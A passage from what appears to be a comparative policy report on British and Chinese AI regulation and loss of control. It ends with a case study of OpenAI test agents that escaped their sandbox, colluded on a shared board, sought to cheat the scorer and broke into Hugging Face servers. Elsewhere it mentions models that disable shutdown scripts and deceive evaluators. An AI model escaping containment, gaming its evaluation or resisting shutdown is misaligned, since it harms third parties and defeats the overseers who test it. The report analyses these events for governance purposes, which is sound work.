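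Nobody had mapped what those regulators' remits might not cover. In December 2024 ai@cam called for an analysis of the gaps and overlaps between them. It also reported on public discussions in Liverpool and Cambridge, where participants wanted public services that use AI to always have a person with the skills and authority to intervene.

Sunak treated the most capable models differently. In November 2023 he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that such models could cause catastrophic harm, and named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one source of it. The declaration was not binding and no British law contains this phrase, but EU lawmakers later used it in recital 110, which helps to interpret the EU's AI Act.

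At the summit Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and research AI safety. Loss of control was among its subjects from the start. The government said the institute was not a regulator, and developers gave it access to their models voluntarily. That year, the government classified AI by its uses when it made rules and by its capabilities when it commissioned research.

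Labour won the election of July 2024 and promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models. *Clause 15*, TheyWorkForYou's transcript of a committee debate on cyber security in February 2026, shows a member of Parliament still asking whether the government would revive the idea of an AI bill. The chair ruled that this was "not relevant now".

### Data centres and growth zones

Labour moved faster on construction, and in September 2024 it designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, a status that energy and water already had. The designation gives operators closer government support against threats such as cyberattacks and extreme weather, but does not by itself impose any duties on them.

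The AI Opportunities Action Plan followed in January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it, and the government agreed to take forward all 50 of his recommendations. One was to expand the publicly funded computing power available to researchers at least twentyfold by 2030. Another was to create "AI growth zones", where data centres would get planning permission and electricity more easily. The government chose Culham in Oxfordshire, the home of Britain's fusion research, as the first zone.

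The main danger in the Action Plan is that Britain will have too little computing power and depend on foreign companies. The Dutch and American infrastructure policies reflect a similar concern. Clifford also wanted regulators to report every year on how they had helped AI-driven innovation and growth, so cautious regulators would have to justify their approach.

However, he recommended that the government continue to support and expand the AI Safety Institute, rather than treating safety research as an obstacle. The institute was compatible with Britain's infrastructure policy because it cost little compared with data centres and could not stop anyone from building them. A proposal to give it legal powers would have been a harder test of whether ministers still cared about safety.

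### The institute's new name

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Nearly all of these security risks involve a person misusing AI. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change.

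He was largely right about loss of control. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. Models at the time could rent computers from a cloud provider and copy their own parameters out of a weakly protected system, but they struggled to pass identity checks. Researchers had probably begun this work under the old name, so the Alignment Project is better evidence. The institute launched it in July 2025 as a fund of about £15 million for research into making AI systems behave as intended.

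The institute's December 2025 report warned that unintended behaviour could in the worst case lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". A speaker quoted the warning in a House of Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief. The institute also found that models' success rate in its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025.

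When the institute was renamed, Kyle narrowed its remit by explicitly excluding bias, but he could have given that instruction under the old name. The American institute, CAISI, also lost "Safety" from its name that year, but its new instructions left loss of control off the list of examples. The instructions ministers give an institute and the staff it already has seem to matter more than its name.

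A security agency can also worry about a danger that has no enemy behind it. According to the House of Lords Library, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned that "non-human, autonomous AI systems" might one day escape human supervision. The Dutch services do similar work, yet in December 2024 they thought it very unlikely that such systems would affect national security. Working in security therefore can't by itself explain the low Dutch estimate. The two assessments may be closer than they sound, because the British warning came later, when there was more evidence, and concerned the future.

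### From existing regulators to a plan for agents

These warnings did not change the government's approach to regulation at first. Westminster Brief records that in January 2026 a minister told the Lords that existing expert regulators would oversee AI, informed by the institute's findings. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a February answer in which Baroness Lloyd, who spoke for the government on technology, listed data protection, competition, equality and online safety among the laws that already applied to AI systems. None of these laws requires a developer to find out whether its model would resist being switched off.

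The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, might have covered AI. The government had introduced it on 12 November 2025 to protect essential services such as energy and health care. In the February committee debate, members proposed naming AI in its incident-reporting rules. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, shared their concern but declined because the Bill specified no other risk factors for reporting (TheyWorkForYou).

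That summer, AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' systems. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that in July Andy Burnham, the new Labour prime minister, disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for AI policy. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that by early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, wanted the Bill to include emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

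On 12 October, Narayan, by then minister for AI in the Cabinet Office, warned Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), of serious incidents in which agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". Acting beyond instructions is a failure in the delegate sense of "agent". Unexpected behaviour could also include pursuing a goal nobody gave the agent, so the phrase covers misalignment without using the word.

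Narayan announced a "specialist capability" for responding to major incidents involving agents, but officials were only beginning to develop it. The Cabinet Office was working with the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and another department to plan the government's response when agents cause serious harm. Officials would need a way to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain it and help the people affected. But containing an agent may require its developer to revoke its access or switch off a model, and a government plan can't oblige a foreign company to do either.

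Narayan was also considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could protect against loss of control. His examples were reporting near misses, reducing AI risks that spread across organisations, and learning from AI incidents. His position had clearly changed since February, when he had not wanted to name AI in the reporting rules. He was the same minister working on the same Bill, which was still about essential services, so the summer's incidents and a new prime minister are more likely to explain the change than a new classification of AI.

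The same statement also used the older descriptions of AI. Narayan predicted that AI would be at least as consequential as the steam engine or the internet, comparisons from the infrastructure frame. He treated it as a tool when he described how government teams had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. His government still called AI an engine of growth while worrying about agents.

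He also reported that the institute's scientists were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers had spent weeks in talks with developers and the American government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. If British law had entitled the institute to see these models, ministers would have had less to negotiate.

### The letter and the four guardrails

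On 29 November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who run the institute, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks, and the government published the letter the next day. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes them as writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They added that there was no reliable evidence that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe. Both warnings concern misalignment, a risk that doesn't depend on anyone misusing AI, and they come from a government body that tests the models itself.

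The two directors were particularly concerned about AI that develops new AI. They noted that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. As developers automate more of this research, fewer people will be able to notice that something has gone wrong.

Burnham took up this warning before a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to accept:

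- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI is a force for good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Burnham plans to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" based on these guardrails. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

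The first guardrail is the most ambitious, and nobody can currently guarantee it. If de Zoete and Burnikell are right, a law that required it literally would prohibit every advanced model. The second and third guardrails are easier to turn into duties, and California's reporting rules and the audits planned in Illinois already do this in part. Burnham could propose similar rules for Britain without waiting for 20 governments to agree.

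On 30 November, the Prime Minister asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations, according to his office. Companies can legally decline this help. Two days earlier, he had asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind how worried they were about the pace of progress.

The government's Budget allocated £500 million to testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks with AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review. The £500 million could fund both a hospital replacing its old computers and a laboratory studying whether models deceive their testers, so it does not measure spending on loss of control.

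The British texts answer the five questions as follows. The last row separates legal duties from plans.

| Question | White paper, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with its AI clause | Four guardrails, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is AI? | A technology whose risks depend on its use | A base for growth that needs computing power and electricity | A source of risk to essential services | Systems that may escape human control |
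| Who holds the duty? | Existing regulators | Mainly the government | Operators and their IT suppliers, possibly AI developers | Developers and governments, if they agree |
| What triggers it? | A use in a regulator's field | The government's own targets | Providing a covered service, a designation or an incident | Not settled |
| Which harms count? | Those that each regulator already covers | Too little computing power, reliance on others | Disrupted or insecure services | Loss of control, concealed risks, misuse |
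| Which instrument applies? | Principles and existing laws | Investment, planning rules | Security duties, incident reports, fines | An international compact and standards |
| Status in early December 2026 | Principles not binding, existing laws in force | Policy, with no safety duties for developers | Not yet law | A proposal for 2027 |

### What a law for essential services can reach

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the only one of these texts that could soon impose new duties. It builds on regulations from 2018, which already require operators in fields such as energy, transport, health and drinking water to secure their computer systems and report serious disruption. The Bill would extend the regulations to large data centres, companies that run other organisations' IT, and companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances. For data centres, this would attach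 legal duties to their status as critical infrastructure.

Under the Bill, an organisation would have 24 hours to report a serious incident and 72 hours to send a fuller account, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Data centres and IT providers would then have to tell any customers the incident had probably harmed. Organisations would also have to report significant incidents that compromised a system's security but had not yet interrupted the service.

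A water company might let an AI agent run its pumps and tell it to cut the electricity bill. If the agent switched off a backup pump and the alarm that would have warned staff, and a town lost its water, the company would have to report this within a day, whether the agent had misread its instructions, learned the wrong goal in training or obeyed a hacker. The company must also manage such risks in advance, for example by not giving the agent control of the alarms. The 2018 regulations already require precautions of this kind, so they are probably the closest thing Britain has in force to a duty to guard against loss of control, even though their drafters were thinking of hackers and power cuts.

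But the water company can only limit what the agent is able to do. It can't see why the agent treated an alarm as an unnecessary expense, and it can't retrain the model. The developer can do both, but it is unclear whether the Bill covers developers at all. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) records amendments that members of the Lords proposed in August to find out whether AI products count as a "relevant digital service".

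One route is the Bill's category of critical suppliers. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* gives the government's examples, which include companies that supply chemicals to waterworks or diagnostics to the National Health Service. As introduced, the Bill let regulators designate a direct supplier to an essential service if the supplier's failure could seriously disrupt that service. A developer that sells a hospital access to its model might meet that test, but the test would be harder to apply to one that only publishes a model for anyone to download.

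On 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement, the government proposed a further clause on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents occur and stop them from happening again. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as allowing the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and penalise those that refuse. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a clause with a modest purpose can create wide powers.

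If Smith is right, the clause could do more about misalignment than the rest of the Bill. If a regulator made a developer test the model behind the water company's agent, and the test showed that the model often disables alarms to save money, the finding would also help factories and offices that use the model, although the Bill does not cover them. But the clause must first become law, and the government must then consult industry and write detailed regulations before developers know what they have to do.

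Smith objects that the clause appeared at the last stage that allowed substantial changes to the Bill, leaving Parliament almost no time to examine it. This is a serious complaint about a power over foreign companies, particularly as Parliament can usually accept or reject the later regulations but not amend them. Smith also argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and that regulation delays access to them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. The British figure predates the clause, so it doesn't measure how much worse the clause would make the delays.

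The Bill's main purpose, to keep essential services running, can also conflict with the usual remedy for an agent out of control, which is to stop it. If a hospital depends on a foreign model to schedule operations, an order to switch the model off would cause the kind of disruption the Bill is supposed to prevent. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the view that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. For the hospital, this could mean keeping a second supplier or a way to schedule by hand, so that switching off the model would be safe.

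Some losses of control would not involve an essential service. A model under test might escape its developer's laboratory and break into a video game company's servers. Neither company would necessarily have to tell the British government, because the games company is not an essential service and the developer may not supply one. A developer would also not necessarily have to report a model that researchers use only to design its successor, the development that worried de Zoete and Burnikell most. The Bill also would not help the family whose AI system bought tickets to the wrong city. It might require the data centre to keep the system running, but not to check what the system buys.

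The gap in reporting near misses is smaller and easier to close. If the water company's software had stopped the agent from disabling the alarm, nothing would have been disrupted and no system's security would have suffered, so the company might have had nothing to report. Yet other companies using the same model would want to know about the attempt. Narayan said in October that near misses were something to consider, and a law on essential services could require operators to report them without any new theory of what AI is.

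The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Bill again on 7 December. Pinsent Masons reported that, even before the AI clause, the government expected the phase-in of the new rules to last into 2029.

Government departments are outside the Bill too. In late November attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI tools. He ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. He also promised to amend the Bill to commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules should apply to its own services.

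## China: online services, infrastructure and controllability

Chinese officials can require any company that offers a generative AI service to the public to provide information about it, including an explanation of its training data and algorithms, whereas British ministers had to negotiate for access to powerful models in 2026. The rules that give Chinese officials this power deal mainly with what AI tells people, because they classify AI as an online information service, like a search engine or a news app. Other Chinese policies treat AI as infrastructure or as a tool for raising productivity, and since 2024 official documents have also described systems that might escape human control. Officials often promise to keep AI "safe and controllable", but they don't always mean the same thing by it.

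### Registering algorithms

China's first binding rules of this kind took effect in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), issued by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, with three other agencies, cover algorithms that recommend, rank, filter or generate information for users, and those that dispatch work. A delivery company must protect couriers' pay and rest when its software assigns orders. A shopping site may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Providers must let people switch off personalised recommendations, and must promote information that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in trending lists.

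A provider must register if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means it could influence what many people think or help them organise. The provider must file its name, the algorithm's type and uses, and a self-assessment within ten working days of launching. It must also carry out a security assessment. Fines for not filing are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), but in serious cases officials can also suspend the service's updates, which would probably cost a large platform far more.

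The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* extended this system to chatbots and image generators in August 2023. They use the same trigger for registration and assessment. The drafters also made the provider responsible as the producer of the content, because a chatbot's answer, unlike a social media post, is not written by a user. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must remove it, take steps such as retraining the model, and report it to the authorities.

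### What the security assessment tests

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, sets out what providers should check. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, it supplies the standard for the assessment in the 2023 measures. A draft described in Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* listed 31 risks in five categories and called for providers to reject any source of training data if more than 5 percent of its content was illegal or inappropriate.

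The assessment covers five categories: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy in services that need to be reliable, such as medical ones. Providers test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. A model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Because the assessment concentrates on training data and answers, a chatbot could fail for repeating banned political claims but pass even if it would resist being shut down.

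Zou and Zhang, two legal scholars, describe the 2023 measures as particularly concerned with the safety and security of information content. The government would probably have put content first whatever it called AI, since its political concern is older than the classification of AI as an information service. In 2017 it already expected AI to help it maintain "social stability". The Cyberspace Administration also had powers over online content that it could apply to a new kind of service, much as EU lawmakers used their powers over goods. The political concern appeared again in September 2026, when the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

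The classification better explains when the duties begin. The 2023 measures do not apply to companies and laboratories that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This exemption makes sense for political content, since answers the public never sees cannot sway public opinion. But it also leaves out a model that escapes during testing. The research exclusion in the EU's AI Act may do the same.

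### Rules for artificial companions

A service can also harm someone through the relationship it creates, even if everything it says is legal. Companion chatbots are an example, and the EU's AI Act may not cover them. China has had rules for services that imitate human interaction since 15 July 2026. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the rules ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under fourteen.

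A University of Cologne blog describes rules that require providers to warn users who seem to be becoming dependent, remind all users after two hours of continuous use, and avoid making it hard to leave. Providers must also complete a security assessment when a service launches, when its technology changes substantially, or when it reaches a million registered or 100,000 monthly users. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised agents in their chatbots before the rules took effect. The rules thus affected products quickly, though disabling a feature doesn't show that the remaining ones are safe.

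China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement of labeling rules for AI-generated content has also intensified. The labeling and companion rules both fit the information-service frame because they concern what people see on a screen and how it affects them.

### Building and spreading AI

China's development plans assign most of the work to the state. The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, describes AI as a strategic technology and a "new engine of economic development". It aims to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Like the American Action Plan of 2025, it presents AI as an international competition. It also acknowledges that China lacks high-end chips and major original results in basic theory.

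The plan includes a programme for "intelligent infrastructure", meaning faster mobile networks, shared databases and supercomputing centres. In this programme, infrastructure is mostly something that AI needs. In April 2020 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, classified AI itself as "new infrastructure", alongside cloud computing and blockchain. This classification made AI a natural subject for public investment but did not require developers to make it safer.

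In August 2025 the State Council moved its focus from developing AI to promoting its use. Its "AI Plus" opinions cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. They call for adoption of new intelligent terminals (such as phones and cars with AI built in), agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but do not define what these are percentages of.

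State Council opinions direct ministries and local governments, and do not by themselves create duties for companies. These particular opinions acknowledge opaque models, hallucinations and discrimination, and call for monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. But a provincial official who has to report progress towards the 70 percent target has a clear reason to promote agents, and no comparable target for checking whether those agents do what people tell them.

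The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, also combines promotion and safety. Its clause on AI commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk assessment and supervision. The consultancy Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, reads the clause as a sign of continued policy attention. Although the law is binding, the clause sets goals for the state and imposes no requirements on developers.

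The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China presented in Shanghai in July 2025, asks countries to build data centres and clean power, and also to assess risks and share information about threats. It is a diplomatic proposal with no legal force.

### What "controllable" means

Translation causes part of the difficulty. CSET notes that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so a phrase that English readers take to be about safe machines may be about state security. "Controllable" has at least three meanings in these texts: that the state can manage AI and its effects, that China does not depend on foreign suppliers, and that people can direct and stop the system.

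Suppose a Chinese city buys an agent to run its traffic lights. The city can order the supplier to change the software, and the agent runs on Chinese chips, so no foreign government can cut off the supply. The agent is then controllable by the state and independent of other countries. It is still not under human control if it has learned to maximise the number of vehicles passing through and blocks the manual override that ambulances need.

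| Text | Wording | What should be under control |
|---|---|---|
| New Generation plan, 2017 | "Secure and controllable" | AI's development and its effects, first on employment and later on social ethics |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | "Safe and reliable" chips and software, without "controllable" | Mainly the supply of technology, since the same article encourages independent innovation |
| Xi Jinping's speech to the Politburo, April 2025 | "Independent and controllable" hardware and software; "safe, reliable and controllable" AI | The supply of technology in one phrase, AI itself in the other |
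| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | "Safe and controllable" as a principle | Not defined |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 2026 | "Safe and controllable"; AI always under human control | The system's behaviour, with foreign supply as a separate risk |

AI Safety in China reported that in April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, held its first session dedicated to AI since 2018. Xi used "controllable" in two senses in one speech. The 2017 plan's call for international study of "robot alienation", a phrase it does not explain, faintly suggests concern about loss of control.

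### Three versions of a safety framework

The clearest statements about human control come from TC260. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) as China's first such document with an explicit loss-of-control scenario. TC260 wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. It also gives more detailed technical advice for each stage of a system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

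TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* replaced the previous version on 14 September 2026. It describes as current some risks that the previous version placed in the future. It lists models that gain unauthorized access to systems, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. As examples, it cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and of models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and raises the question of whether its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control.

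Version 3.0 also describes AI in three ways and links each to different risks. As a product of information technology, AI has technical flaws. As a tool for raising productivity, it can be misused. As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, it can disrupt society and might even escape human control. This is unusually direct evidence that officials connect how they describe AI with the harms they list.

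TC260 lists deception and refusal to shut down as technical flaws, alongside hallucinations and biased data. It could therefore include misalignment while describing AI as information technology, without classifying it as an agent. TC260 gives agents a separate list of risks, such as excessive permissions, misunderstood intentions and corrupted memories, and an appendix on managing them. It also counts dependence on foreign suppliers as a technical risk, because some countries use export controls to cut off chips and software.

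None of the three versions is binding. TC260 organised research institutes and companies to write the latest one under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's official announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In an interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, called the framework a guide, not a mandatory law, but added that regulators can judge companies against it. The drafters make promoting innovation the "first priority", so a company could also cite the framework when it objects to a costly precaution.

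### Rules for agents

China issued more specific policies on agents in 2026. In May, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued joint guidelines that ask developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and say that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own. This provision is more useful than most other countries' laws to the family whose AI system bought non-refundable tickets to the wrong city. They could have stopped the purchase if the system had shown them the booking and waited for approval.

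In June the government introduced its first national standard for connecting agents, which gives them digital identities. According to Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, the standard is meant to lower costs and improve security so that more companies adopt agents. In November Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and other companies launched a voluntary pact on agents with a research institute under the industry ministry. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight commitments, including strengthening security and speeding up the use of agents in industry. The companies thus promise both to restrain agents and to spread their use, which is also what the government wants.

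Courts may give these texts some practical force. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion under which someone harmed by generative AI software must show that the provider was at fault. The standard is stricter for AI with a physical body, such as a robot. An official commentary adds that greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. A judge deciding whether a provider was careful enough could plausibly consult the May guidelines and ask whether the provider had built in a way to interrupt the agent.

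The classification does seem to matter here, because if the same model misjudged a distance, what the claimant had to prove would depend on whether the model was giving advice on a screen or moving a robot's arm. The court may have good reason for this distinction, since a robot can injure a bystander who never chose to use it, but an agent without a body can also do serious damage, such as emptying a bank account.

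The five questions show how differently the main texts distribute duties.

| Question | Algorithm and generative AI rules | AI Plus opinions | Safety framework 3.0 | May 2026 agent guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is AI? | An online information service | A technology to spread through the economy and government | Information technology, a tool, and an extension of human intelligence | A system that acts with considerable autonomy |
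| Who holds the duty? | The service provider | Ministries and local governments | Developers, providers and users, without legal force | Mainly developers |
| What triggers it? | Offering a service to the public; registration if it can influence opinion | Adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 | Nothing in law; precautions grow with the level of risk | Developing or running an agent |
| Which harms count? | Banned content, discrimination, unfair treatment of users and workers | Mainly slow adoption, with some technical risks | Technical flaws, misuse, social disruption, loss of control | Attacks, system flaws, operational loss of control |
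| Which instrument applies? | Registration, assessments, fines, suspension | Policy targets and public support | Voluntary guidance | Official guidance |

### Policy signal or advice?

Specialists disagree about how much the talk of losing control will change what companies have to do. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, acknowledge that version 2.0 of the framework is not binding, but think it may indicate what future standards and perhaps regulations will contain. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called that version a "major leap" from preventing risks in general to keeping technology under human control. Wang wrote this on the regulator's website, so it is better evidence of how the regulator wants people to read the framework than of what the regulator will do.

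Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is more cautious. It argues that academic debate has limited influence on Chinese policy, and that the Cyberspace Administration uses TC260's yearly updates to stay influential without passing new binding laws. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that American leaders will not take Chinese speeches about safety seriously unless China binds its own companies at least as strictly as California's SB 53 does.

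Xi's involvement supports Sheehan and Singer. In July 2026 he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", and TC260 used almost the same words two months later. His statement gives officials a reason to act but doesn't specify how. China also rejected an American proposal that September to slow the development of frontier models. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said Beijing sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability". A government can refuse to slow development and still regulate it, so the refusal is weak evidence of whether rules will follow. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

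The history of the content tests is probably the best guide. TC260 published its requirements for generative AI as a technical document in February 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) turned them into a national standard, which took effect 20 months after that document was published. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that ignores it may have trouble with the security assessment that the law requires. TC260's advice can therefore become close to compulsory without a new law. If that assessment came to include a test of whether a model accepts shutdown, the warnings about control would affect every large chatbot in practice.

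That had an existing legal duty to build on, however, and no such duty covers loss of control before a service reaches the public. The models show little sign of change so far. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in a May 2026 headline that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, though the trend may not be unique to China.

A broader AI law could apply earlier, during training or internal use. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into such legislation. Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have written model laws, but the government has not adopted any of them.

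## One incident under three classifications: the 2026 Hugging Face breach

China has no legal duty that covers loss of control before a service reaches the public, and the EU's product rules may not apply until then either. This gap became a practical problem in July 2026, when AI agents in an internal test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. Product law, infrastructure law and rules about agents assign different duties for this incident.

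### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of characters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and meant to keep them off the internet. Most of the agents behind the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

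Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents that were supposed to work alone set up a shared message board, got onto the internet and looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

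By then the agents could produce the correct answers. But they believed the scorer would also check whether they had found the answers in the intended way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

OpenAI's technical report gives the main dates:

- **Late May:** A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
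- **27 June:** A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the test but advise that there is no need to stop.
- **5 July:** OpenAI discovers that someone or something has taken over an internal system. It repairs the system and resumes testing two days later.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and download four private code repositories.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the break-in.
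- **20 July:** OpenAI links its own agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.

Wijk and colleagues, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but not how the company had handled the earlier warnings. They had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of the evidence. The evidence of what OpenAI knew and when therefore comes largely from the company itself.

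### A model that nobody could buy

OpenAI had not placed the research model on the market, so product law barely applies to it. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a think-tank analysis, notes that the EU's AI Act excludes research and testing done before a model is placed on the market. The Commission has left open whether some internal uses count as such placement.

GPT-5.6 Sol complicates matters because OpenAI sells it to customers. One GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI's duties for a model on the EU market continue throughout the model's lifecycle, and the Code of Practice it signed sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The EU rules may therefore have covered only this smaller part of the break-in, and the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August.

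It is also hard to find an injured buyer. Hugging Face had not bought the research model, and its known costs, such as investigating the attack and rebuilding servers, are financial losses that product liability usually excludes.

It is also unclear whether a safety check before sale would have found a defect. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks surrounding systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT customers get. An inspector testing the customers' version might have had good reason to pass it, while agents without those safeguards were attacking other companies from the laboratory.

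### An attack with two operators

If AI is infrastructure, the relevant companies are Hugging Face, which operated the systems that the agents broke into, and OpenAI, which operated the systems they came from. Breach-reporting rules generally require the victim to report. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches, but that no comparable rule requires an AI developer to tell the public when its models escape.

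Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack within days and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know which model had powered it. Breach rules generally concern what data an intruder reached and who must be told, so a victim can comply without identifying the source.

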